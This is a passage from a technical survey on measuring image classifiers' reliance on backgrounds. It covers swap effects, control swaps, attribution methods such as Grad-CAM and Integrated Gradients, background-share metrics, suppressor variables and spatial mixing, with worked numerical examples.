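Accuracy also does not measure changes that leave the predicted label the same. If a new background lowers the probability of "insect" from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction is still correct, so the image adds nothing to the accuracy gap. A much smaller drop, from 0.51 to 0.49 between two classes, changes the prediction and counts in full. For this reason, *Inference Dynamics* can treat a cue as evidence that the classifier used even if the predicted label does not change.

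### The swap effect

The swap effect keeps the information that accuracy discards. For object i, it is

$$\Delta_i = q(x_i^{\text{same}}) - q(x_i^{\text{rand}})$$

where the two images x show the same object on its Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand backgrounds, and q is a score that the network gives. A positive value means that the network supports the class more strongly when the background fits. Because every object has its own value, researchers can examine the gains and losses separately before averaging them.

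The choice of score can change which network shows the larger effect. Lei You's audit of 72 models, which pairs the images in this way, treats differences below 0.02 in the true-class probability as no effect. Probabilities change little when the network is very confident. In the example with the leaf and the road, the probability of "insect" falls from 0.95 to 0.27 in the weak network and from above 0.99 to 0.88 in the strong one. But the lead in the scores falls by 4 points in the weak network and by 6 in the strong one.

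*Inference Dynamics* uses the pre-softmax score of the class that the network predicts on the unaltered image. This avoids the flattening of softmax probabilities near 0 and 1 but can miss a change in the prediction. If a road raises the "vehicle" score above the "insect" score without changing the insect score, the prediction changes but the measured effect is zero. The change would show up in a margin, which is the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes.

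### Swaps that keep the type of background

Replacing a leaf background with a road changes the class that the background suggests, but the road may also be brighter or more cluttered. Any new scene could shift the scores somewhat. Much of this cancels out in the average gap, because Mixed-Same already has a new scene behind each object, but it doesn't cancel out in the swap effect of a single object.

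A same-type control swap, such as replacing one forest background with another, estimates the size of this disturbance. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) made four composites for each of 5,794 land birds and waterbirds, 23,176 in all, keeping the bird's size and position fixed. They tested three vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. For each model, they divided the margin's average absolute change when the background switched between land and water by its average absolute change when the background was swapped for another of the same type.

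| Model | Ratio of land–water swaps to same-type swaps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the type of background made no difference. All three ratios are clearly higher, although SigLIP's misses the study's criterion that the lower end of the interval reach 1.5. The direction of the changes also suggests that the type of background matters. Moving birds from an unusual type of background to their usual one improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving them the other way lowered it in all 12. The comparisons covered two ways of describing the classes.

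But same-type swaps, which replace one land scene with another or one water scene with another, changed the margin by 60 to 72% as much as switching between land and water. So when a single bird's background is switched between land and water, much of the apparent reliance on background type could come from the particular scenes. Sahoo and colleagues name scene variation and compositing faults as limits on a causal interpretation.

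ImageNet-9 has only one Mixed-Same image per object, so it can't provide this control without new composites. A second same-class background for each object would be enough. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could make these composites. It can paste an object onto its own background with the hole filled in, onto a background from the same class, or onto one from any class. The paper uses the system to train networks and to measure how much they rely on backgrounds.

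*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models and reports that recognition declines steadily as the new background gets further in meaning from the old one. Mixed-Rand includes both near and distant backgrounds, since a dog may be placed in a scene from the "carnivore" class or one from the "fish" class. A difference in size between two swap effects may therefore reflect this distance rather than how much the network relies on the background.

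### Plain and textured backgrounds

Replacing the background with a plain colour avoids having to choose a scene. It removes the support of a fitting background without adding evidence for another class, so it measures something different from the gap. For the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, accuracy was 84.1% with black backgrounds, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. Black isn't neutral, but treating it as neutral roughly divides the 14.3-point gap into 5.8 points of help from fitting backgrounds and 8.5 points of harm from random ones.

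Li's results with plain grey backgrounds look quite different. Most of the 64 combinations of object and background lowered the selecting classifiers' average accuracy compared with the same objects on grey, including combinations where the background fit the object, and none raised it by more than 1.3 points. For aeroplanes, accuracy was slightly lower on clouds than on grey, and 51 points lower on buildings than on grey.

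Sehwag and colleagues tested their 32 networks on images with white and textured backgrounds. On ImageNet, both backgrounds reduced accuracy substantially, though more accurate networks lost less. The researchers also tested two other photo collections, VOC12 and Caltech101. Accuracy on VOC12 fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% and 74%, respectively. Both backgrounds remove the original scene completely, so the extra 29-point loss with textures on VOC12 must come from the textures themselves.

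Newer networks may be less sensitive to the choice of replacement background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, all 35 models classified objects alone with similar accuracy whether the background was black, white or a random noise pattern. All of them also classified backgrounds alone better than chance. A network with stable accuracy across these replacements may therefore still use the original background when it is present.

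## Measuring the share of attribution on the background

The background share reduces a saliency map to one number, which researchers can then compare with the background gap or the swap effect. For a map with score A_p at pixel p, and a foreground mask M_p that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share is

$$B = \frac{\sum_p A_p\,(1 - M_p)}{\sum_p A_p}$$

The background share is the sum of the scores outside the object divided by the sum of all scores. For example, if the scores add up to 45 on an insect (the object) and 30 on a leaf (the background), the background share is 30/75, or 40%. Adhikari and colleagues use this formula, dividing by the total because it differs from image to image. You's formula adds up the absolute scores in the region where two images differ and doesn't divide, so a map with larger scores everywhere gets a larger result.

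The score A_p means something different in each attribution method. The choice of class, sign and map size can also change the background share by tens of percentage points.

### How each method produces its scores

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each respond to one kind of pattern, such as legs or wheels. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score S_c with respect to every cell of feature map F^k and averages these derivatives over the map's Z cells. The average is the weight of that feature map. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

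$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose that for "insect", the leg map has a weight of 2 and the wheel map a weight of −1. A cell with a leg activation of 3 and a wheel activation of 1 scores 5. A cell with no leg activation and a wheel activation of 4 scores −4, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and because keeping them made localisation worse. This is reasonable for localisation, but it also removes any background that counts against the class.

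The result is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, so researchers enlarge it to the size of the image. Several related methods change the weights or the layers. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the derivatives to cover objects more fully. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, so it needs no derivatives. Layer-CAM, which Nguyen, Pham and Vo describe in their survey *xAI-CV* (2025), combines maps from several layers to get finer detail.

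Input×Gradient scores each pixel by multiplying its value by the derivative of the class score. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues showed in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that in a deep network, the derivatives can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. The SmoothGrad method adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their derivative maps. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

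*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates another weakness of derivatives. In its example, an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output. A leaf could likewise get no score because more leaf evidence would not change the network's output.

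Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image. It gradually turns the baseline into the photograph x, averages the derivatives of the output F along the way, and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

$$A_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_p}\,dt$$

These scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the probability of "insect" is 0.84 for the photograph and 0.01 for the black image, the scores add up to 0.83. If 0.33 of that falls on the leaf, the background share is 40%. Because of completeness, this share can be read as a definite part of the network's output. In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores still add up to approximately F(x) − F(x′).

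The baseline still affects the share. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, because they don't differ from the baseline. The background share is therefore zero on Only-FG images, where the background is black, even if the black area changes the prediction. If the image shows a black beetle on a green leaf, the beetle gets almost no score, so nearly all the attribution falls on the leaf, even if the network doesn't rely on the leaf. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for Input×Gradient when black is encoded as zero.

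FullGrad, from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), also uses the network's bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds to its calculations. In ReLU networks, the Input×Gradient scores and the contributions of all the biases add up to the class score, with no baseline needed.

However, the FullGrad map is not complete. Srinivas and Fleuret make it by taking absolute values, rescaling each component to the range from 0 to 1, enlarging it and adding everything up. Rescaling can greatly change the background's share. If one component contributes 5 at a single point on the object and another contributes 0.05 at a single point on the background, the background's share is about 1%. After rescaling, both components peak at 1, and the share is 50%. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that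 the practical version leaves out the bias of the final layer.

Occlusion and RISE change the image and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion with a sliding grey square to test whether a network relied on the object or its surroundings. *RISE* (2018) hides many random parts of the image at once. According to the formula in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), RISE's score for a pixel is essentially the average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible.

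A pixel that has no effect on the model's output gets a positive RISE score, equal to the average output over all masks. Suppose background pixels have no effect and score 0.30, while object pixels score 0.40. If the background covers 70% of the image, its share of the attribution is 0.21/0.33, or 64%. Subtracting 0.30 from every score would reduce that share to zero.

| Method | Smallest region with its own score | Negative scores? | What the scores add up to |
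|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a late layer | No | Nothing fixed |
| Input×Gradient | Pixel | Yes | The class score, but only in ReLU networks without biases |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Yes | Nothing fixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Yes | Output for the image minus output for the baseline |
| FullGrad map | Pixel, mixed with coarser layers | No | Nothing fixed |
| Occlusion | Covered square | Yes | Nothing fixed |
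| RISE | Roughly one cell of a coarse mask | No | Nothing fixed |

### The class that the map explains

Each map explains one output, and researchers choose different outputs. Adhikari and colleagues explain the network's predicted class, while You explains the probability of the true broad class. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses the true class to compare attribution methods visually and the predicted class to look for the causes of errors.

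A saliency map for the predicted class is the same as one for the true class when the prediction is right. But suppose a network classifies an insect on a road as a vehicle. A good map for "vehicle" should highlight the road, and a good map for "insect" should highlight the insect. The same image then has a high or low background share depending on which class the map explains. A study that explains the predicted class may find larger background shares on misclassified images partly for this reason.

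Real maps don't always follow this pattern. In an example from Adhikari and colleagues, a ResNet-50's predictions for a picture of a sofa reflected the lakeside setting, but the Grad-CAM map for its top prediction highlighted the sofa. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at each layer, produced nearly identical maps for different classes, so the choice of class hardly matters for this method.

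ImageNet-9 adds a complication, because it counts an answer as right if the network picks any kind of insect. A map for one species of beetle also highlights details that only distinguish it from other beetles. Explaining the summed probability of all insect classes, P_B, avoids most of this. Its derivative at pixel p is

$$\frac{\partial P_B}{\partial x_p} = P_B\,(1 - P_B)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{in}} - \bar g_{\text{out}}\big)$$

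Here ḡ_in is the average derivative of the insect class scores, weighted by their probabilities, and ḡ_out is the same average for all other classes. A detail that raises the score of one beetle class and lowers another's largely cancels out in ḡ_in. The factor P_B(1 − P_B) is tiny when P_B is near 0 or 1, but it is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the background share of a plain derivative map.

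Grad-CAM maps usually explain a class score before the softmax. Such a map has no counterpart to ḡ_out, so when it explains a class other than "vehicle", it misses a road that only raises the "vehicle" score. A swap effect based on the same pre-softmax score misses it too.

### Positive and negative scores

A leaf can contain some pixels that support "insect" and others that count against it, so the background's share of attribution depends on how one adds up their scores. In this invented map, the scores add up to 6.

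| Region | Sum of positive scores | Sum of negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 6 | −1 |
| Leaf | 3 | −2 |

The background share is 1/6 (17%) with signed scores, 3/9 (33%) with only the positive scores, and 5/12 (42%) with absolute values.

Signed scores preserve completeness and are closest to the swap effect, in which support and opposition from the same background also offset each other. But a signed share can be negative or exceed 100%. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues report that in a network that predicts the activity of molecules, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. If the positive and negative scores nearly cancel over the whole image, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the share becomes meaningless.

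Absolute values avoid this problem and include background that counts against the class. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values made clearer maps for ImageNet, where the sign of a derivative may depend on lighting. For example, derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background.

The drawback of absolute values is that they also include noise. Random positive and negative scores cancel in a signed sum, but their absolute values add up, mostly on the background if it covers most of the image. SmoothGrad's formula averages the signed maps, so much of the noise cancels, but it would remain if one took absolute values before averaging.

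Preparing a map for display can also change the background share. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping the highest scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels otherwise leave the rest of the picture almost black. Suppose a map has 100 pixels, 70 of them background, and one object pixel scores 50 while every other pixel scores 1. The background share is 70/149, or 47%, but capping the top score at 1 raises it to 70%. The share should therefore come from the original scores, not from the picture in a paper.

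### Coarse maps and wrong masks

Enlarging a coarse map moves some of the object's score onto the background. For example, if a map of 14 by 14 cells covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is 16 pixels wide. If the object is a square 64 pixels wide that fits the cells exactly, and the map has a score of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, its background share before enlargement is zero.

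Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge a map, replaces the sharp step at the object's edge with a gradual slope 16 pixels wide. Half of the slope lies outside the object, which raises the background share to 12%. With the 7-by-7 grid of a ResNet-50's last layer, the slope is 32 pixels wide and the share is 23%. The share rises even though the network's use of the background hasn't changed. The effect is larger for small objects, so the network appears to rely more on the background when objects are small. It also makes Grad-CAM shares hard to compare across networks with different grids.

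One can reduce the problem by shrinking the mask to the map's grid, so that a cell half covered by the object counts half towards each region. The cells at the edge are still ambiguous, but interpolation no longer adds to the error.

Mask errors also shift the share, and equally large errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose an object covers 30% of the image and receives 60% of the score, with the score spread evenly within the object and within the background. If the mask misses a tenth of the object, 6 points of the score move to the background, and the share rises from 40% to 46%. If the mask instead includes an equally large strip of background, the share falls by only about 2 points, because background pixels have lower scores. The error can be much larger if the map concentrates on the part the mask misses.

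Newer segmentation programs should help. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* compares masks from GroundedSAM, a program that finds objects from a text description, with the ImageNet-S masks for 12,419 photographs. On average, the overlap between the two masks was 93% of the total area they covered.

### Correcting for the area of the background

A large background receives a large share of the attribution even if the map is uninformative. If the background covers 70% of the image, a uniform map puts 70% of the attribution on it. A measured share of 50% is then below the uniform share, although it sounds like strong reliance on the background.

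To correct for this, divide each region's share of the score by its share of the area. The background has 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, and the object has 0.50/0.30, or 1.67. Dividing 0.71 by 1.67 gives 0.43, so an average background pixel has 0.43 times the score of an average object pixel. In general, if the background covers a fraction a of the image and has a share B, this ratio is

$$R = \frac{B/a}{(1-B)/(1-a)}$$

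A ratio of 1 means that the map does not distinguish the object from the background. A 50% share can correspond to very different ratios.

| Area of the background | Background share | Score of a background pixel relative to an object pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.11 |

The map favours the background in the top row and strongly favours the object in the bottom row. Raw shares therefore can't show which photograph's map focuses most on the background, unless the objects are about the same size.

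Adhikari and colleagues found similar background shares for objects that cover 30 to 50% of the image and objects that cover less than 20%. They concluded that an object's size has no marked effect on how much a model uses the context. But if the shares are equal, the ratio of attribution per background pixel to attribution per object pixel is much lower for the small objects. For example, if the share were 40% in both groups, the ratio would be 0.44 where the background covers 60% of the image and 0.12 where it covers 85%.

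The corrected ratio is better for judging whether a map singles out the background, while the raw share is better for measuring the total credit the method gives the background. Thousands of leaf pixels can each add very little to the output and still add a lot together. With a complete method such as Integrated Gradients, the raw share measures this combined contribution, and the correction hides it.

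Some comparisons don't need the correction for area. A Mixed-Same image and its Mixed-Rand partner contain the same object at the same size, so a difference in their shares can't come from area. The same is true of two networks tested on the same photographs. Adhikari and colleagues left out images in which the background covers 30% or less, which limits the variation in area but doesn't remove it.

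### When methods disagree about one model

Two attribution methods can produce different shares even with the same image, class, sign and mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, and the way a method hides pixels. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

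Two attribution methods can both satisfy completeness and still give different background shares. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Suppose the first input is evidence from the object and the second is evidence from the background. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the object, because the object's evidence is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input half the credit. Both sets of scores add up to the output, but the background share is 0% with Integrated Gradients and 50% with Shapley–Shubik. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

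A complete method can also disagree with the derivatives. In an example from Srinivas and Fleuret, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both are above 1. If x₁ is the brightness of the object and x₂ that of the background, then above 1 the output is three times as sensitive to the object as to the background, and a map of plain derivatives would give the background 25% of the credit. Integrated Gradients gives it 58% when both inputs are 1.5 and 38% when both are 4. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can in general be complete and also depend only on the network's local behaviour, as the derivatives do.

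*Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026) contains a disagreement on real images. It introduces CCI, an attribution method for the vision-language model CLIP. CCI divides an image into patches and groups them into seven clusters of similar content. It hides one cluster at a time from the network and records how much the match between the image and the class description falls. Each patch's attribution is the drop for its cluster divided by the sum of all the drops.

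*Concept Regions Matter* compares CCI with TextSpan, another method for explaining CLIP, on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. For misclassified images, the mean background attention was 0.164 with CCI and 0.042 with TextSpan. The paper takes the larger figure as evidence that CCI is better at diagnosing reliance on misleading backgrounds.

The figures don't support that conclusion. If a higher value were better, a uniform map would beat most methods, since it gives background pixels the same score as object pixels. The paper also doesn't define "mean background attention". If it is the average value of the CCI map over background pixels, a map that scored all seven clusters equally would reach 1/7, or 0.143, which is close to the reported 0.164. TextSpan's scores may be on a different scale, which would explain part of the nearly fourfold difference.

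The inference also requires that the background caused the errors. That is plausible for some errors, because Sahoo and colleagues found that switching between land and water backgrounds changes CLIP's accuracy on similar composites. But a network can also confuse two birds that look alike. On CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with usual and unusual backgrounds, Agarwal and colleagues themselves attribute only 6.7% of CLIP's errors to the background and 60.4% to confusion between similar classes. They used CCI maps to identify the background errors, so these percentages aren't an independent check on CCI either.

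The same paper has better evidence for CCI. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels of ImageNet photographs with noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and measured CLIP's accuracy as they went. Accuracy averaged 0.181 with CCI's ranking and 0.246 with the next best method's, so CCI was better at finding pixels that CLIP needed. However, the test didn't include TextSpan or measure reliance on backgrounds separately.

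To decide between the two methods, one could move each misclassified bird to the other type of background, with a same-type swap as a control, and measure how much CLIP's scores change. The better method for this purpose would give high background scores to the birds that the swap affects most and low scores to those it barely affects. *Concept Regions Matter* reports no such swap for the Waterbirds images.

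## Why the share and the accuracy drop can disagree

Even a saliency map that measured the background's evidence perfectly could fail to predict how much accuracy a network loses when backgrounds change. The background share compares the background's evidence with the object's, while accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. The share and the accuracy drop can also disagree because real networks can use a background that gives no clue about the class, and because they move information between background and object locations as they process an image.

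### How much margin the object leaves

Suppose a network's margin, the lead of the right class over the strongest wrong one, is the evidence from the object, o, plus the evidence from the background. A matching background adds b to the margin, and a mismatched one subtracts b:

$$m_{\text{match}} = o + b, \qquad m_{\text{mismatch}} = o - b$$

If a map gives each region exactly its evidence, the background share on the matching image is b/(o + b). The table compares three invented networks on four images each.

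| Network | Object evidence | b | Average background share | Margins, matching | Margins, mismatched | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 25% | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 points |
| B | 0.5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 29% | 1.5, 6, 6, 6 | −0.5, 4, 4, 4 | 25 points |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 40% | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 points |

Network C has the largest share but loses no accuracy, because the object alone is enough to give the right class the highest score. B's average share is only 4 points larger than A's, yet B gets one image in four wrong after the swap. The background influences A and B equally, since b is 1 in both, but B barely recognises the object in the image it gets wrong.

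Swapping the background turns a right answer into a wrong one when o lies between −b and b. The accuracy drop counts only the objects in that range, regardless of how strongly the background affects the others.

The average share doesn't show how many images have a share above 50%, and in this model the proportion of such images equals the accuracy lost. This is because the background supplies more than half of the margin when the object's evidence is smaller than b. Network B has one image with a share of 67% and three with a share of 17%. Counting the images above 50% would have given the correct accuracy drop for all three networks.

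The 50% cut-off holds only if a mismatched background subtracts exactly as much as a matching one adds. If it subtracts twice as much, the answer changes once the share exceeds a third. This ratio varies between real backgrounds, so no single cut-off would work for all of them.

In this model, the swap effect doesn't depend on the object's evidence. The swap lowers the margin by 2b, which is 2 points in A and B and 4 in C. But doubling all of a network's scores doubles its swap effect without changing any share or prediction, so raw swap effects are hard to compare between networks.

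Treating b as constant is also a simplification. *Inference Dynamics* removed either the background or an object that tends to appear with the class from pictures of birds and cars, then measured how far a network's score fell. The score fell by at least 0.25 in 62.8% of cases, by at least 0.5 in 51.4% and by at least 1 in 35.7%.

### What the background's scores add up to

A complete attribution method, whose scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, does measure something definite in the additive model. Write the margin as G(object) + H. With Integrated Gradients, the derivatives for the background pixels involve only H, so the signed scores of those pixels add up to

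$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{background}} A_p = H(\text{leaf}) - H(\text{baseline})$$

Setting the background to the baseline while leaving the object unchanged lowers the margin by exactly the sum of the background scores. If a black background counts as zero evidence, the sum for network A is 1, and blackening the background lowers its margin from 4 to 3. The equality holds only if the scores keep their signs and are not divided by the map's total.

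A swap replaces the leaf with another scene, not with the baseline:

$$H(\text{leaf}) - H(\text{road}) = \big[H(\text{leaf}) - H(\text{baseline})\big] - \big[H(\text{road}) - H(\text{baseline})\big]$$

The map of the original photograph gives only the first bracket, because the road isn't in that photograph. Network A loses 2 points in the swap if the road's evidence is −1 and 5 points if it is −4, but the map is the same in both cases. The missing part can be large. According to the comparison with black backgrounds, harm from the new backgrounds accounted for roughly 8.5 points of the 14.3-point gap for the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L.

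A second map, made for the composite image, would supply the information missing from the first. But anyone who has the composite can directly compare the network's outputs on it and on the original image.

In a non-linear network, even the effect of removing the background can differ from the background's sum. Let x be the object's evidence and y the background's, both 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Suppose one network outputs the smaller of x + y and 1, so either kind of evidence is enough, and another outputs x times y, so it needs both. Integrated Gradients assigns the background 0.5 out of 1 in each network, so the background's sum and share are the same in both. But removing the background leaves the first network's output at 1 and reduces the second's to 0.

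### Backgrounds that cancel noise

A background can also help a network without containing any clue about the class. A suppressor variable is an input with no statistical link to the label that a model still uses, to cancel noise in other inputs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain the idea with an invented blood test for diabetes. The patient's glucose level is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

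where C is the amount of carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast, and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

In this example, breakfast doesn't cause diabetes, and C helps to diagnose it only when the glucose level is also known. By the formula, a glucose level of 140 means a 93% probability of diabetes if C was 60, but only about 0.1% if C was 120, because the large breakfast already explains the high reading. Shapley values average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs, so they give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

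Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting, weather and things that partly cover the object could be suppressors in photographs, but they do not present these as measured cases.

A simpler example with two inputs shows what happens to a map. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use

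$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad \text{output} = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

Here z is the class, either 1 or −1, and η is noise. For example, the network might have to tell light beetles from dark ones. The first input is the beetle's brightness in the photograph, the second is the leaf's brightness, and η is the lighting, which affects both equally. The leaf's brightness contains no information about the beetle's class, but subtracting it from the beetle's brightness removes the effect of the lighting.

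For a light beetle in bright light, with z = 1 and η = 2, the beetle input is 3 and the leaf input is 2. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so a map of their absolute values puts half the attribution on the leaf. Input×Gradient, or Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, gives the beetle 3 and the leaf −2. The leaf's share is 40% if computed from absolute values, 0% from positive scores only, and −200% from signed scores.

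The leaf can even get more weight than the beetle. If the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical, the best linear model multiplies the second input by −c·s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on the first, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With the variances that Wilming and colleagues plot, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 is enough to give the suppressor slightly more weight.

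Haufe and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME among the attribution methods that credit suppressors, but their list does not include Grad-CAM. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) benchmarked popular methods and found that many perform poorly when suppressors are present.

Deleting the suppressor wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's predictions depend on it. Wilming and colleagues calculate that removing the second input raises the mean squared error by α²c²s₁², where α is the weight on the first input. Shuffling the second input between examples raises the error by twice as much, because the shuffled values add their own noise. Either test would seem to confirm a map that highlights the leaf.

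On ImageNet-9, however, a suppressor should leave the background gap at zero, because Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both take the background from a different photograph. The lighting on the leaf therefore no longer matches the lighting on the beetle in either set.

Suppose the lighting is 2 or −2 with equal probability, whatever the class. The network gets every original photograph right. In half of the composites, the two regions have the same lighting and the network is right. In the rest, the mismatch shifts the output by 4, towards the right class half the time and towards the wrong one otherwise. Accuracy is therefore 75% on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

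The background gap is zero, but the leaf gets 50% of the attribution in a map of absolute derivatives and either 40% or 67%, depending on the image, in a map of absolute Input×Gradient scores. The 25-point loss occurs between Original and Mixed-Same, which the gap excludes by design. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points there. Some of that loss could have the same cause, but the ImageNet-9 results can't separate it from damage to the cut-out objects.

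### Error or true report?

Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, any credit to the leaf is wrong. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-input example and reflects this view in its title.

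*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right kind of attribution depends on its purpose. SHAP hides an input by replacing its value. It can draw the replacement without regard to the remaining inputs, which keeps the explanation true to the model, or draw one that fits them, which keeps it true to the data. But Haufe and colleagues list both versions among the methods that credit suppressors.

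The beetle network uses the leaf's pixels, since changing only the leaf changes the output. A map that highlights the leaf therefore accurately reflects the computation, but it doesn't show that the network recognises beetles by their leaves. Haufe and colleagues point out that even the phrase "using a feature" is doubtful here. If the lighting of the whole scene changes, the beetle and leaf inputs shift together and the output stays the same, whereas a background swap changes only the leaf input.

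The leaf's share is therefore an acceptable guide to which pixels affect the output, but a poor predictor of the background gap, which measures whether the background suggests a class.

One remedy is to relate each input to the output separately. This gives the leaf a score of zero, because its brightness has no correlation with the beetle network's output. But it misses inputs that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a label that is the product of two independent coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. That example doesn't quite work, because a flip of 0 already fixes the product at 0. It works if each flip is worth −1 or 1, because knowing one flip then doesn't help predict the product.

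Martin and Haufe propose calculating what would happen if someone set the other inputs by hand. In the diabetes example, setting the glucose level by hand breaks its link to breakfast, and the score for breakfast falls to zero. The calculation requires knowing which variables cause which, and this generally can't be learned from data alone.

Not all unexpected attribution comes from suppressors, as the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues showed.

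### How information leaves the background

Inside a network, information spreads between image locations, so the internal state at one location carries information from others. This is called spatial mixing. It means that the background's evidence does not stay in the background, contrary to what we have assumed so far.

In a convolutional network, each location combines values from a small neighbourhood in the layer below. After one layer with a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, a location depends on 3 by 3 pixels, after two layers on 5 by 5, and after three on 7 by 7. If R is the width of this area and J is the distance in pixels between neighbouring locations, a layer with a neighbourhood of width k and a step of s changes them to

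$$R' = R + (k-1)\,J, \qquad J' = s\,J$$

Each layer that halves the resolution has a step of 2, which doubles the growth of R in all later layers. In a ResNet-50, R exceeds 400 pixels by the last layer, although the image is 224 pixels wide. The state at a location over the insect can therefore depend on any part of the leaf. A vision transformer can mix information sooner, because attention in the first block lets each image patch draw on every other patch.

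These figures measure only how far information could travel. To test whether that information affects the prediction, *Inference Dynamics* replaced the states at background locations one layer at a time.

The researchers run the network on two versions of an image, such as a bird on land and the same bird on water. At a chosen layer, they copy the states at the background locations from the second run into the first, leave the states over the bird unchanged, and run the remaining layers. They then repeat this at the next layer, starting again from the two original runs.

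They calculate two scores at each layer. Locality is the fraction of the total difference between the two runs that lies at background locations:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{background}} a_l(u)}{\sum_{u} a_l(u)}$$

Here a_l(u) is the size of the difference between the two states at location u in layer l. Locality is 1 at the input if only background pixels differ, and it falls as the states over the bird begin to differ too.

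Withdrawability measures how much of the background's effect on the output the replacement undoes:

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

In this formula, x is the first image and x′ the second, z is the score of the class that the network predicts for the first image, and z_l is that score after the replacement at layer l. Suppose the score is 8 with the land background and 5 with the water background. If replacing the background states at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, withdrawability is 0.9, and nearly all of the effect still passes through the background locations. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the effect by then reaches the output through other locations.

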